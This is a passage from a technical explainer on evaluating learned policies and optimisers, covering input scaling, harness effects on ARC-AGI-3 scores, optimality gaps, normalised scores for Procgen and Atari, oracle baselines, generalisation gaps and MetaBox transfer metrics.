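Both columns contain the same information about the pole. But the mass never varied in training, so its input was constant and the policies could not learn how to respond to it. Suppose a network multiplies this input by 0.5. With the first divisor, the input's contribution rises from 0.5 in training to 50 at a mass of 1, which far outweighs inputs such as the pole's angle. With the second, it rises from 0.005 to 0.5. The better scaling probably worked by keeping an uninformative input small, not by helping the policy use the mass.

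Smaller errors of scale did little harm. On another control task, Beukman and colleagues tried divisors from 0.1 to 15 instead of the usual 5, and both designs still beat the policy that ignored the context. The policies for that task had trained on several contexts, and the test values were at most twice as large as the training values.

Inputs that are irrelevant to the task can also hurt performance if their values in testing fall outside the range seen in training. In a further CartPole experiment, the pole's length varied and the policies received extra inputs that were always 1 in training and 0 in testing. One such input had little effect, but with 20 or more, Concat's score fell sharply. If a network gives each of 20 such inputs a weight of 0.1, they add a total of 2 to its calculation in training and nothing in testing. The Decision Adapter with 100 irrelevant inputs still did far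 better than Concat with 20. When the irrelevant inputs varied slightly around 1 in both training and testing, the designs performed similarly.

### Comparing algorithms or comparing scalings

If one research group had tested Concat with a divisor of 0.01 and another had tested the Decision Adapter with a divisor of 1, much of the difference in their scores would have come from the divisor, but it would have looked like strong evidence for the Decision Adapter. Someone who saw only the results for 0.01 might conclude that information about the pole's mass harms a policy.

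Beukman and colleagues' standard rule, which divides each context value by the largest one in training, does not prevent this, because here it gives 0.01, the divisor that failed. The better choice, 1, reflects the range of the test, which a designer may not know in advance. They suggest dividing by a larger value than training alone would require. Whiteson and colleagues' experiment with observation ranges, described earlier, raises a related issue, because a method that receives the correct range in advance already has part of the solution.

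Reinforcement learning papers often compare a new algorithm with published scores for older ones. If the new program also rescales its inputs, clips extreme values or removes irrelevant inputs, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in scores is due to the algorithm.

### The same model with two setups

It can be unclear what counts as part of a language-model agent's input. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, which builds tests of general reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the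 baseline.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models; on the standard setup, it scored 70.3% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The known differences between the setups concern memory, so there is no clear reason to credit the gap of about 30 points to a better representation of the games.

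ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups in its results for the preceding model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Neither change affects how the program encodes the grid. The difference between the setups is more like that between policies with and without memory than that between two scalings of a pole's mass, although in a broad sense the model's representation includes everything it receives, including its record of earlier steps.

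An earlier experiment shows how much memory can affect scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the standard setup as of July, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

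The setup also changes how much other choices appear to matter. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with different settings for how much it reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of setting changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard setup and by about 3 points in the adapted setup. The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings. With both at the maximum setting, the two setups' scores differ by 35.9 points.

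Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, comes closer to a change of representation. It has the model identify objects in the grid and write the game's rules as a program, which it tests against what happens in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way. But Schema also uses the program to plan, and it reruns games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and keeps the better result. The gain therefore reflects the planning and the reruns as well as the new representation.

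Competition scores are just as hard to attribute to particular parts of a system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard with limited hardware and nine hours of computing. The system's agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

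ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that provider-specific settings would make comparisons unfair, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI replies, in effect, that results from a setup its customers don't use are weak evidence of how its models perform in practice. Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels. Comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other can reverse a ranking. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, according to Faisal, and leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points, but it ranks lower if that score is compared with the 100% that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved on a non-standard setup.

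### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare algorithms, researchers should give each one the same information, encoded and scaled the same way. If a new algorithm comes with a new encoding, they can test every combination of algorithm and encoding. Suppose the percentages of solved instances are as follows:

| | Raw inputs | Rescaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 40 | 80 |
| New algorithm | 75 | 82 |

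A paper that compares the new algorithm on rescaled inputs with the old one on raw inputs would report a lead of 42 points. When both use rescaled inputs, the lead is 2 points. The new algorithm's advantage is mainly that it performs better on raw inputs, which is useful to someone who doesn't know the right scale in advance.

Methods cannot always receive identical inputs, because a graph network needs links between cities while an ordinary network needs a list. In that case, researchers should give each method an encoding that suits it, choose that encoding using instances outside the final test, and spend equal effort tuning each method. They should report the constants they used for rescaling and whether these came from the training instances, known physical limits or the test range. For tests on larger instances, they should also report the instance sizes used in training, the rule for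 linking cities and the source of any normalisation statistics.

The same description should include the computing allowed during the test. For a tour solver, this means the number of candidate tours it may examine. For a language-model agent, it includes how much reasoning the agent may do, what information it may keep between actions, and whether it can write and run programs. ARC Prize treats the score from a GPT-6 Astra run with such tools as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

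## Putting results from different instances on one scale

Even when two policies receive the same inputs and computing time, their results on different instances may be in different units. Suppose two policies, P and Q, are each run on two instances where the goal is to minimise cost. The table gives their costs, the best known cost of each instance, and the cost a random policy reaches.

| | Best known | Random | Policy P | Policy Q |
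|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| Instance 2 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,020 |

If policy P does better on instance 1 and policy Q does better on instance 2, which policy is better overall depends on how we combine the results.

### Why the winner changes

P's costs average 555.5 and Q's average 517, so Q has the better raw average. Instance 1 has almost no influence on this result, since Q would still average only 520 if it had matched the random policy's cost of 20 there. The imbalance can be far greater in real tests. In Huang and colleagues' test on 16 functions, described earlier, Bent Cigar alone accounts for almost 99% of the sum of the average final costs, so a raw average would mostly measure how well the optimiser did on that function.

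The *gap to best known* expresses the excess cost as a share of the best known cost. If c is the policy's cost and b is the best known cost, it is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{c-b}{b}.$$

P is 10% above the best known cost on both instances. Q is 40% above it on instance 1 and 2% above it on instance 2, an average of 21%, so P does better on this measure.

Another option is to measure how much of the distance from random to best known the policy has covered. With r for the random policy's cost, this *random-to-best score* is

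$$\text{score} = \frac{r-c}{r-b}.$$

The normalised score is 0 for the random policy and 1 for the best known solution. P scores 0.9 on instance 1 and 0.5 on instance 2, an average of 0.70. Q scores 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.75, so Q again has the higher average. But if the random policy's cost on instance 2 had been 1,400 instead of 1,200, P would have averaged 0.825 and Q 0.775, putting P ahead even though both policies had found the same solutions.

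The reversals happen because these measures weight the instances differently. Each measure divides all the costs on an instance by a fixed number, and a larger divisor makes differences on that instance count for less. P's cost is 3 units lower than Q's on instance 1, and Q's is 80 units lower than P's on instance 2. P therefore scores better whenever one unit of cost on instance 1 counts for more than 80/3 (about 27) units on instance 2.

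| Measure | Divisor, instance 1 | Divisor, instance 2 | Units on instance 2 that equal one on instance 1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | Q |
| Random-to-best score | 10 | 200 | 20 | Q |
| Random-to-best score, if random were 1,400 | 10 | 400 | 40 | P |
| Cost divided by random | 20 | 1,200 | 60 | P |
| Gap to best known | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | P |

Some of the measures also subtract a constant from each cost. When two policies are tested on the same instances, this shifts both their scores by the same amount, so only the divisors can affect which policy scores better.

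### Two kinds of gap

The gap to best known has no upper limit. A tour ten times as long as the best known one has a gap of 900%, and a few such tours can dominate an average. The *bounded gap*, which the optimisation literature calls the primal gap, avoids this by dividing by the larger of the two costs. For positive costs, it is

$$\text{bounded gap} = \frac{|c-b|}{\max(c,b)}.$$

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the bounded gap to compare solvers on eight kinds of problem, including the travelling salesperson problem. If a solver returns an invalid solution, such as a delivery plan that overloads a vehicle, the paper sets its gap to 1, which is worse than any valid solution can score. The ordinary gap has no natural value for a failure, so researchers who use it have to choose a penalty or leave the instance out, and leaving it out makes the solver look better than it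 is.

Both measures are often given as percentages, and papers on routing mostly use the ordinary gap, as Feng and colleagues point out in a footnote. If the policy's cost is at least the best known cost, a bounded gap p and an ordinary gap g are related by

$$g=\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p=\frac{g}{1+g}.$$

| Bounded gap | Gap to best known | Cost relative to best known |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 1.01 times |
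| 10% | 11.1% | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 100% | 2 times |
| 77% | 335% | 4.35 times |
| 90% | 900% | 10 times |

The ordinary gap and the bounded gap are almost the same for good solutions, so confusing them does little harm, but they differ greatly for poor ones. LEHD, a network trained on examples of good tours rather than by reinforcement learning, has an average bounded gap of 77% on Feng and colleagues' hard travelling salesperson instances. A tour with a bounded gap of 77% is more than four times as long as the best known tour, while one with an ordinary gap of 77% is less than twice as long.

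The conversion is exact for one solution but not for an average. Bounded gaps of 64% and 90% average 77%, but they correspond to ordinary gaps of 178% and 900%, which average 539%. Converting the 77% average directly gives 335%, which is the lowest average ordinary gap consistent with it. Calculating the actual average requires the results for each instance.

A single bad result also raises the average ordinary gap more than the average bounded gap. Suppose a solver is 5% above the best known cost on nine instances and 900% above it on a tenth. Its ordinary gap averages 94.5% and its bounded gap 13.3%. The ordinary average makes the solver look terrible because of one instance, while the bounded average partly hides how badly it failed there. P's bounded gap averages 9.1% and Q's 15.3%, so P does better on both measures.

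### Adding a constant to every cost

Both gaps depend on where the zero of the cost scale lies. Suppose every solution to instance 1 includes a fixed fee of 1,000. The best known cost becomes 1,010, the random policy's cost 1,020, P's cost 1,011 and Q's cost 1,014. The fee doesn't change which solution is better or by how much, but P's gap on instance 1 falls from 10% to 0.1% and Q's from 40% to 0.4%. The average gap is now 5.0% for P and 1.2% for Q, so Q ranks ahead of P. The random-to-best scores stay the same, because the fee cancels in both differences.

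A percentage gap is easy to interpret for tours because a length of zero means no travel. In function minimisation, the zero point is often arbitrary.

Values near zero also cause problems. If the best known value is 0.001 and a policy reaches 0.1, the gap is 9,900%, even if the difference is too small to matter. If the best known value is exactly zero, the gap is undefined. Negative values can give the gap the wrong sign. If the best known value is −10 and a policy reaches −8, the formula gives −20%, as if the policy had beaten the best known solution.

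Dividing by the absolute value of the best known cost keeps the gap's sign correct for maximisation problems, which Feng and colleagues turn into minimisation by negating the objective. In one of their problems, the solver looks for the largest set of points in a network in which no two are linked. If it finds 8 points and the best known set has 10, the costs are −8 and −10. With absolute values in the denominators, both gaps are 20%, because the best known cost now has the larger absolute value. If one cost is positive and the other negative, the bounded formula can give a value above 1, and the usual definition then sets the gap to 1.

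### Dividing by the result of random search

In function minimisation, the lowest possible value may be unknown, but anyone can run a random search. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *DesignX*, use one as their reference point. Their system uses reinforcement learning to train two networks. One assembles an optimiser from ready-made parts to suit the problem, and the other adjusts its settings as it runs. Guo and colleagues consider it unfair to average raw values from functions with different scales. For each test function, they therefore draw random points, as many as the optimisers are allowed to evaluate, and keep the lowest value found, s. An optimiser that reaches c then scores

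$$\frac{c}{s}.$$

For positive values, lower scores are better, and 1 means that the optimiser did no better than random search. On 3,200 test functions from the same generator as the training functions, DesignX averages 0.083, compared with 0.146 for a group of hand-designed optimisers published since 2020.

Because this score has only one reference point, it also depends on where zero lies. Guo and colleagues tested DesignX on fitting proteins together, where the objective is an energy, and compared it with optimisers written by three general language models. DesignX scored 0.969 and the others 0.971 or 0.972. The reported standard deviations are only a few millionths, so the differences are probably not due to chance. But the scores don't show whether the differences are large. Suppose random search reaches 1,000 and an optimiser reaches 969, which gives it a score of 0.969. If the lowest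 possible value is 968, the optimiser has achieved 31 of the 32 units of improvement available, but if the lowest possible value is 0, it has achieved only 31 of 1,000.

Negative energies reverse the meaning of the score. When random search finds −10, an optimiser that finds −12 scores 1.2 and one that finds −8 scores 0.8, although −12 is the better result.

The size of the search space also matters. Guo and colleagues' functions have between 5 and 50 variables, and random search tends to get much closer to the minimum with 5 than with 50, so its result is a stricter reference on small problems. With 50 variables, s can be so large that all reasonable optimisers score close to 0, and the differences between them barely affect the average.

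### Scales with two reference points

The Celsius scale fixes 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water. A score with two reference points works in the same way, and neither a change of unit nor an added constant affects it. In Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a normalised score is by definition a linear rescaling of this kind:

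$$\frac{R-R_0}{R_1-R_0},$$

where R is the result, R₀ is the result that scores 0 and R₁ is the result that scores 1. The formula works for returns, which should be high, and for costs, which should be low. The scores in the table differ only in their reference points.

| Score | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-to-best | Random policy | Best known solution |
| Random-to-human | Random policy | Average human player |
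| Procgen | Policy trained without seeing the game | Highest achievable return, or an estimate of it |
| Remaining cost | Lowest possible value | Value at the start of the run |
| Fixed-to-oracle | Best single setting for all instances | Best setting for each instance |

The random-to-human score is the usual one for Atari games. It has no fixed upper limit, because an agent can play better than a person. If random play earns 100 points in one game, an average human 1,100 and the agent 2,100, the agent scores 2. If random play earns 10 points in another game, the human 12 and the agent 30, the agent scores 10. The second game then counts for five times as much as the first in the average, mainly because the human hardly did better than random play. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a few games often dominate the average for similar reasons. The human reference also depends on who played and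 how long they had practised, so a score of 1 may be hard to reach in one game and easy in another.

Huang and colleagues score optimisers by the remaining cost, described earlier, where lower is better. Because this score depends on the starting point, two equally good solutions can score differently. If the lowest possible value is 0, a run that starts at 1,000 and ends at 10 scores 0.01, while a run that starts at 100 and ends at 10 scores 0.1. To compare optimisers fairly on this score, researchers have to start them from the same points or average over enough starting points for the differences to even out.

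DesignX uses this scale for its training rewards, but its published results use one based on random search. Training and final evaluation therefore weight the functions differently, so a policy that is better by one measure may be worse by the other.

A linear scale also hides differences between very small values. On one of Guo and colleagues' test functions, DesignX reached an average value of about 0.0000005, while hand-designed optimisers from before 2000 reached about 0.0014, nearly 3,000 times as much. If random search had reached 1 on that function, the scores would differ by only 0.0014. A logarithmic scale would show the difference clearly, which is useful to researchers studying how fast optimisers converge.

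### Using a rival as the reference point

Researchers sometimes report the percentage by which a new method reduces the final cost reached by an old one. Huang and colleagues did this after using a language model to adapt a reward function from one learned optimiser to another. The adapted reward lowered the final cost on 13 of 16 functions. On the Discus function, the cost fell from 6.48 to 0.0004, a reduction of 99.99%. On Schwefel, it rose from 0.277 to 0.655, which counts as a reduction of −137%.

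Percentage reductions can't exceed 100%, but percentage increases have no limit, so averages of these percentages are misleading. Suppose lower scores are better, and method A scores 1 on one instance and 10 on another, while method B scores 10 and 1. A's score is 90% lower than B's on the first instance and 900% higher on the second, an average increase of 405%. B's average increase relative to A is also 405%. Each method therefore appears far worse than the other, although their scores are the same with the instances swapped. Averaging the logarithms of the score ratios would correctly show a tie.

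### What a score of zero means in Procgen

For the Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues define the normalised return as

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

with fixed constants for each game and difficulty setting. They chose the constants to bound the returns approximately, so that scores almost always lie between 0 and 1.

Later papers describe the lower constant in different ways. Trumpp and colleagues use Cobbe and colleagues' constants and write that a score of 0 is equivalent to a random policy. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, say only that the constants approximately bound the return. Cobbe and colleagues obtained the lower constants by training a policy with masked observations, according to the appendix of their original paper. This policy can't see the level,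 but it still learns from rewards. In a platform game, it could learn that running to the right and jumping often works.

Such a policy can do well. In CoinRun, the lower constant is 5 and the upper one is 10, the value of the coin, so the policy with masked observations finished about half of the levels. An agent that finishes 90% of levels has an average return of 9 and a normalised score of 0.8, while one that finishes 60% scores 0.2. A reader who assumes that 0 means random play might mistakenly conclude that the second agent has only just started to learn.

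In some games, the two descriptions nearly match. In Keshari's experiments, described earlier, random play averaged 3.15 on new levels of Heist and 1.17 on new levels of Miner. The lower constants for the easy setting are 3.5 and 1.5, so the normalised scores for random play would be about −0.05 and −0.03. These two results don't show how close random play comes to the lower constant in the other fourteen games.

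A trained agent can also score below zero. In *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) tested agents on harder versions of six Procgen games that are meant to require memory. They set their own lower constants by the same method, training an agent on fully masked observations. A negative score therefore means that an agent did worse than one that learned without seeing the game, though it may still have done better than random play. After 25 million steps, two standard PPO agents, one with memory and one without, had negative scores in Jumper and Heist, and the one without memory also had a negative score in Caveflyer. Paischer and colleagues suggest that misleading background details may have distracted these agents, while the agent that saw nothing couldn't be distracted.

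The upper constants come from three methods. For 11 of the games, Cobbe and colleagues could work out the highest return directly. For Caveflyer, Chaser and Climber, they generated many levels and averaged the highest achievable reward. For StarPilot and Fruitbot, they used the score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion steps, 40 times the usual amount, with batches eight times the usual size. After watching these agents, they judged them very close to optimal. A better agent could therefore score above 1 in these two games, whereas in the others 1 is a calculated limit. They also estimate that up to 1% of levels may be impossible to finish, so even a perfect agent might fall slightly short of 1 in some games.

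The normalisation constants depend on the difficulty setting. In StarPilot, they are 2.5 and 64 for easy levels, and 1.5 and 35 for hard ones. A return of 30 becomes 0.45 with the easy constants and 0.85 with the hard ones. A paper that reports only normalised scores should state which constants it used.

### One setting for all instances, or the best for each

A policy that adjusts an algorithm's settings may beat random search easily and still be of little use, because a well-chosen fixed setting might do just as well. Adriaensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to configure an algorithm: one setting for all instances, a separate setting for each instance, and settings that change during the run. The first two are natural baselines for the third.

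Suppose users can set an algorithm's step size to small, medium or large, and the algorithm has the following costs on two instances.

| | Small | Medium | Large | Best for each instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Instance B | 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 35 | 25 | 35 | 15 |

The best single setting is medium, with an average cost of 25. An *oracle*, an imaginary selector that always knows which setting will turn out best, picks small for instance A and large for instance B, for an average of 15. With F for the average cost of the best single setting, O for the oracle's and C for the policy's, the fixed-to-oracle score is

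$$\frac{F-C}{F-O}.$$

A policy with an average cost of 17 scores 0.8, which means it achieves 80% of the improvement possible from choosing the best fixed setting for each instance. A policy with an average cost of 27 scores −0.2, so its users would do better using medium for every instance.

A policy that changes settings during the run can beat the oracle, so the oracle is not an upper limit for such a policy. If large steps work best at the start and small ones at the end, the policy could reach an average cost of 13 and score 1.2. Adriaensen and colleagues cite an example from AI planning, in which a program searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal. Switching between search heuristics during the run can beat choosing the best single heuristic for each instance. Agents trained on a single instance don't provide an upper limit either, since in Benjamins and colleagues' experiment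 they did worse than agents trained on several.

The score uses averages over all instances because it often can't be computed for a single instance. If medium is the best setting for some instance, F and O are equal there and the denominator is zero. But averaging raw costs lets large instances dominate again. Researchers can avoid this by converting the costs to gaps or another common scale before averaging them.

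Chance can also make an oracle look too good, just as it inflates the score of the best of several checkpoints. Suppose three settings each have a true cost of 20, and their measured costs vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the three measured costs, which the oracle picks, averages about 18.3. The remedy is again to choose the setting on one batch of runs and measure its cost on another.

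### When the best known solution improves

A best known solution is the best found so far, and a better one may exist. If a policy's tour has length 1,050 and the best known length is 1,000, the gap is 5%. If someone later finds a tour of length 980, the gap rises to 7.1%, even though the policy hasn't changed. Gaps from papers published in different years may therefore be based on different best known lengths, even for the same instance.

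Finding a better solution can change a ranking. On the random-to-best score, Q beats P by 0.75 to 0.70. If someone found a solution to instance 2 with a cost of 900, Q's average would fall to 0.60 and P's to 0.617, putting P ahead. The distance between random and best known on instance 2 would grow from 200 to 300, which would shrink Q's scoring advantage there.

Feng and colleagues try to reduce such problems by publishing one list of best known values for all their test instances. They collected the values from papers and competition results and checked them by running leading solvers. When an instance had no known value or the published one was out of date, they ran a leading solver for up to two hours and used the result as the reference.

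These references differ in quality, which the gap alone doesn't show. On an instance where the best known cost is the true minimum, a gap of 2% means that the solution's cost is 2% above the minimum. If the reference comes from a two-hour run that ended 8% above the true minimum, the same gap means a cost about 10% above it. Feng and colleagues point out that the gap doesn't directly reflect how hard an instance is. A small gap may only mean that the reference solver also did poorly.

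A solver may also beat the best known value. If its cost is 990 and the best known cost is 1,000, the ordinary gap is −1%, which correctly shows an improvement. The bounded gap is +1%, as if the solver had done worse, because it uses the absolute difference. Researchers therefore need to update the best known value before they compute bounded gaps. If they also publish the raw cost for each instance and the reference values they used, others can recalculate the gaps when better solutions appear.

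### How much each instance should count

Rescaling cannot determine how much each instance should count. The gap to best known gives saving one unit on instance 1 the same weight as saving 100 units on instance 2. If the costs are litres of fuel and one company pays for both, this weighting is wrong, because a litre costs the same on either route. The company should add up the raw costs and choose Q, which uses 77 litres less in total. If the instances belong to two customers who each care about their own percentage of waste, the average gap is more suitable, and P is the better choice. If instance 2 comes up ten times as often as instance 1, its results should count ten times as much on whichever scale is used. Q would then have the lower gap even on average, at 5.5% against P's 10%.

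Organisers sometimes choose to weight games unequally. Mohanty and colleagues describe a competition in which participants submitted programs that learned to play Procgen games. In the first main round, the organisers tested each program on three public games and on Caterpillar, a new game hidden from participants. Each public game counted for one sixth of the total and Caterpillar for half. The organisers wanted to encourage participants to submit their programs early instead of only experimenting on the public games by themselves.

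The weights could change which program won. A program that scored 0.9 on each of the three public games and 0.3 on Caterpillar would have a plain average of 0.75, beating a program that scored 0.7 on all four. Under the competition's weights, which gave the hidden game half the total, it would score 0.60 and lose. The final evaluation weighted its 16 public and 4 hidden games equally, so the hidden games' share fell to a fifth.

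## Measuring the drop from training to test

A common scale lets researchers compare a policy's results on its training instances with its results on new ones. The usual measure is the *generalisation gap*. Kirk and colleagues define it as the policy's expected return on the training instances minus its expected return on the test instances:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi)=J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

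In CoinRun, the small network trained on 100 levels solved 99.5% of them and 66.8% of new ones, so its gap between training and test was 32.7 percentage points. This gap is unrelated to the gap to the best known solution, which compares two solutions to the same instance.

Researchers use a small generalisation gap to support three different claims: that the policy has overfitted little, that it performs well on new instances, and that it will maintain its performance when the instance distribution changes. The gap is direct evidence only about overfitting, and only if the training and test instances are equally hard.

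### Small gaps and poor policies

A policy that acts at random learns nothing about its training levels, so its gap should be close to zero. In Keshari's experiments with Heist, it was 0.39, which must come from chance or from slightly easier training levels. The trained agents did no better than random play on new levels, and their gap was 1.54 after the shorter training and 3.94 after the longer one. The growing gap shows that the agents memorised their levels, but choosing the policy with the smallest gap would mean choosing random play.

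Cobbe and colleagues met the same problem in Procgen. They recommend training on 500 levels of each game at the hard setting, because that is roughly the number at which agents start to generalise. With this training set, the gap was fairly small in some games, but only because the agents did poorly on both training and new levels.

The gap can also be misleading when both policies are good. In CoinRun, the small network trained on 16,000 levels had a gap of 1.6 percentage points and solved 87.6% of new levels. IMPALA-CNN, trained on 2,000 levels, had a gap about four times as large, at 6.9 points, but solved more of the new levels (90.9%).

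A method can shrink the gap by making the policy worse on its training levels. The weight penalty that Bertran and colleagues tried on CoinRun narrowed the gap by 0.20, but 0.18 of that came from a lower training score. Kirk and colleagues think such a method may still be useful when combined with one that raises the training score, provided the two don't interfere.

### Harder and easier test instances

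Suppose a policy solves 95% of easy levels and 60% of hard ones, whether or not it has trained on them, so it has not overfitted. If half of its training levels are hard, it solves 77.5% of the training set. The gap between its training and test scores then depends only on the proportion of hard levels in the test set.

| Share of hard levels in the test | Levels solved | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
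| 50% | 77.5% | 0 points |
| 80% | 67% | 10.5 points |
| 20% | 88% | −10.5 points |

An easy test can also hide overfitting. Suppose a second policy has memorised some of the training levels and solves 88% of them, but does no better than the first policy on new levels. On the test with 20% hard levels, it also solves 88%, so its gap is zero. A test with the same mix of easy and hard levels as the training set would have shown a gap of 10.5 points.

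Differences in scale have a similar effect. Optimal tours of 100 random cities are on average 2.06 units longer than those of 50, so a policy that always finds the optimal tour would still have a gap of 2.06 if it were trained on 50 cities and tested on 100. Kirk and colleagues note that when rewards are not comparable between training and testing, the size of the gap may mean little, and researchers can use it only to compare algorithms.

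Testing on two sets of new levels helps to separate these causes. Suppose a policy solves 90% of its training levels, 80% of new levels from the same generator and 55% of levels from a second generator. The first drop, of 10 points, is due to overfitting, apart from chance differences between the levels. The further drop of 25 points occurs either because the second generator's levels are harder or because the policy's skills don't suit them. Comparing the policy with one trained on the second generator helps to distinguish these explanations. If that policy solves only 60% of new levels from the second generator, the original policy is 5 points behind it, and most of the 25-point drop probably reflects harder levels.

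### When the gap is useful

Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap in addition to test performance. They argue that a high test score on a benchmark is an uncertain guide to performance elsewhere, because benchmark tasks are often very different from the tasks people want to solve and results depend heavily on tuning. If algorithm A has the better test score but a much larger gap than algorithm B, a user may prefer B in a new setting, because B's performance there may stay closer to its training performance.

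This argument depends on whether the gap predicts further losses. Suppose algorithm A scores 90 in training and 70 in testing, while algorithm B scores 68 and 65. If each algorithm's score falls by the same amount again in a new setting, A drops to 50 and B to 62, so B is the better choice. If both lose 10 points instead, A still leads by 60 to 55.

A gap measured on instances from the training distribution helps little in choosing between these forecasts. For example, Joshi and colleagues' networks in which each node summed its neighbours' contributions were weak only on instances larger than those in training.

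Kirk and colleagues therefore advise researchers to focus on performance in specific settings, such as those with visual distractions or sparse rewards. They suggest using the gap to break ties between algorithms with similar test scores, or to inform users who value a predictable result more than the highest expected one. When two algorithms have equal test scores, the one with the smaller gap is more predictable but no better at the task, since its gap is smaller only because it scored lower in training.

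### Comparing with a policy trained on the target

*MetaBox* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a reference policy of the kind described above. It is a software platform for training and testing learned optimisers, which are policies that control a search algorithm. Its test suites are collections of functions to minimise.

Their *meta generalisation decay* (MGD) requires training the same method twice, once on suite A and once on suite B. Both policies then face the same test functions from suite B. If they score S_A and S_B, the decay is

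$$\mathrm{MGD}(A,B)=100\left(1-\frac{S_A}{S_B}\right)\%.$$

In the example with two generators, scores of 55 and 60 give a decay of 8.3%. The decay compares two policies on the same set of instances, whereas the generalisation gap compares one policy on two sets. Harder test functions affect both policies, so difficulty alone is not mistaken for a failure to generalise.

Ma and colleagues applied the measure to LDE, which uses reinforcement learning to set the parameters of differential evolution. Differential evolution is a search algorithm that keeps a population of solutions and creates new ones from the differences between them.

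| LDE trained on | Tested on | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy functions | Standard functions | 2.222% |
| Standard functions | Noisy functions | −7.049% |
| Protein docking | Noisy functions | −7.006% |

A negative decay means the policy trained elsewhere did better than the one trained on the target suite. Noise may have made the training rewards less reliable, but Ma and colleagues did not test this and say such effects are hard to interpret. The first two rows also show that transfer can differ by direction.

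A method that learns nothing has a decay of zero, because its two policies perform alike. So although the measure corrects for the difficulty of the test, it can make a useless method look good, as the generalisation gap can.

The score in the formula is also hard to read. MetaBox's *aggregated evaluation indicator* (AEI) combines the best value found, the number of function evaluations and the running time. For each of K test functions, the program takes logarithms of these quantities, expresses them in standard deviations from the results of random search, and arranges them so that higher is better. It then calculates

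$$\mathrm{AEI}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(Z^{k}_{\text{value}}+Z^{k}_{\text{evaluations}}+Z^{k}_{\text{time}}\right).$$

A function where the three terms add up to 3 contributes about 20 to the sum, and one where they add up to 1 contributes about 2.7. A few very good results can therefore dominate the average. A policy can also make up for worse solutions by finishing sooner, so a decay of 2% does not mean its solutions are 2% worse.

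Ma and colleagues' *meta transfer efficiency* (MTE) measures whether earlier training saves time when the policy continues to train on the new suite:

$$\mathrm{MTE}(A,B)=100\left(1-\frac{T_{\text{fine-tune}}}{T_{\text{scratch}}}\right)\%.$$

T_scratch is the training time a new policy needs to reach its highest return on suite B. T_fine-tune is the time a policy already trained on suite A needs to reach the same return. A value of zero or less suggests that the earlier training did not help or even slowed learning on suite B. The formula leaves out the time spent on suite A, so a positive value means a real saving in training time only if that policy already exists or will be reused.

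For LDE, moving from noisy to standard functions gave an efficiency of 20%. If training from scratch takes 100 hours, the pretrained policy needs 80. The decay for the same move was only 2.222%, so the policy was already almost as good as the specialist but still needed most of the usual training to match the specialist's best return. The two results are not quite comparable, because the decay is based on the AEI and the efficiency on the return. The efficiency is also not a zero-shot result, because the policy trains on the new suite.

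### Relative change and Anti-NFL

MetaBox-v2, the platform's 2025 version, has an indicator called *Anti-NFL*, which measures how a policy's performance changes from its training suite to several others. NFL stands for "no free lunch", a theorem stating that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible function. If P_train is the policy's performance on the training suite and P_b its performance on test suite b, the indicator for B test suites is

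$$\text{Anti-NFL}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{P_b-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{train}}}\right).$$

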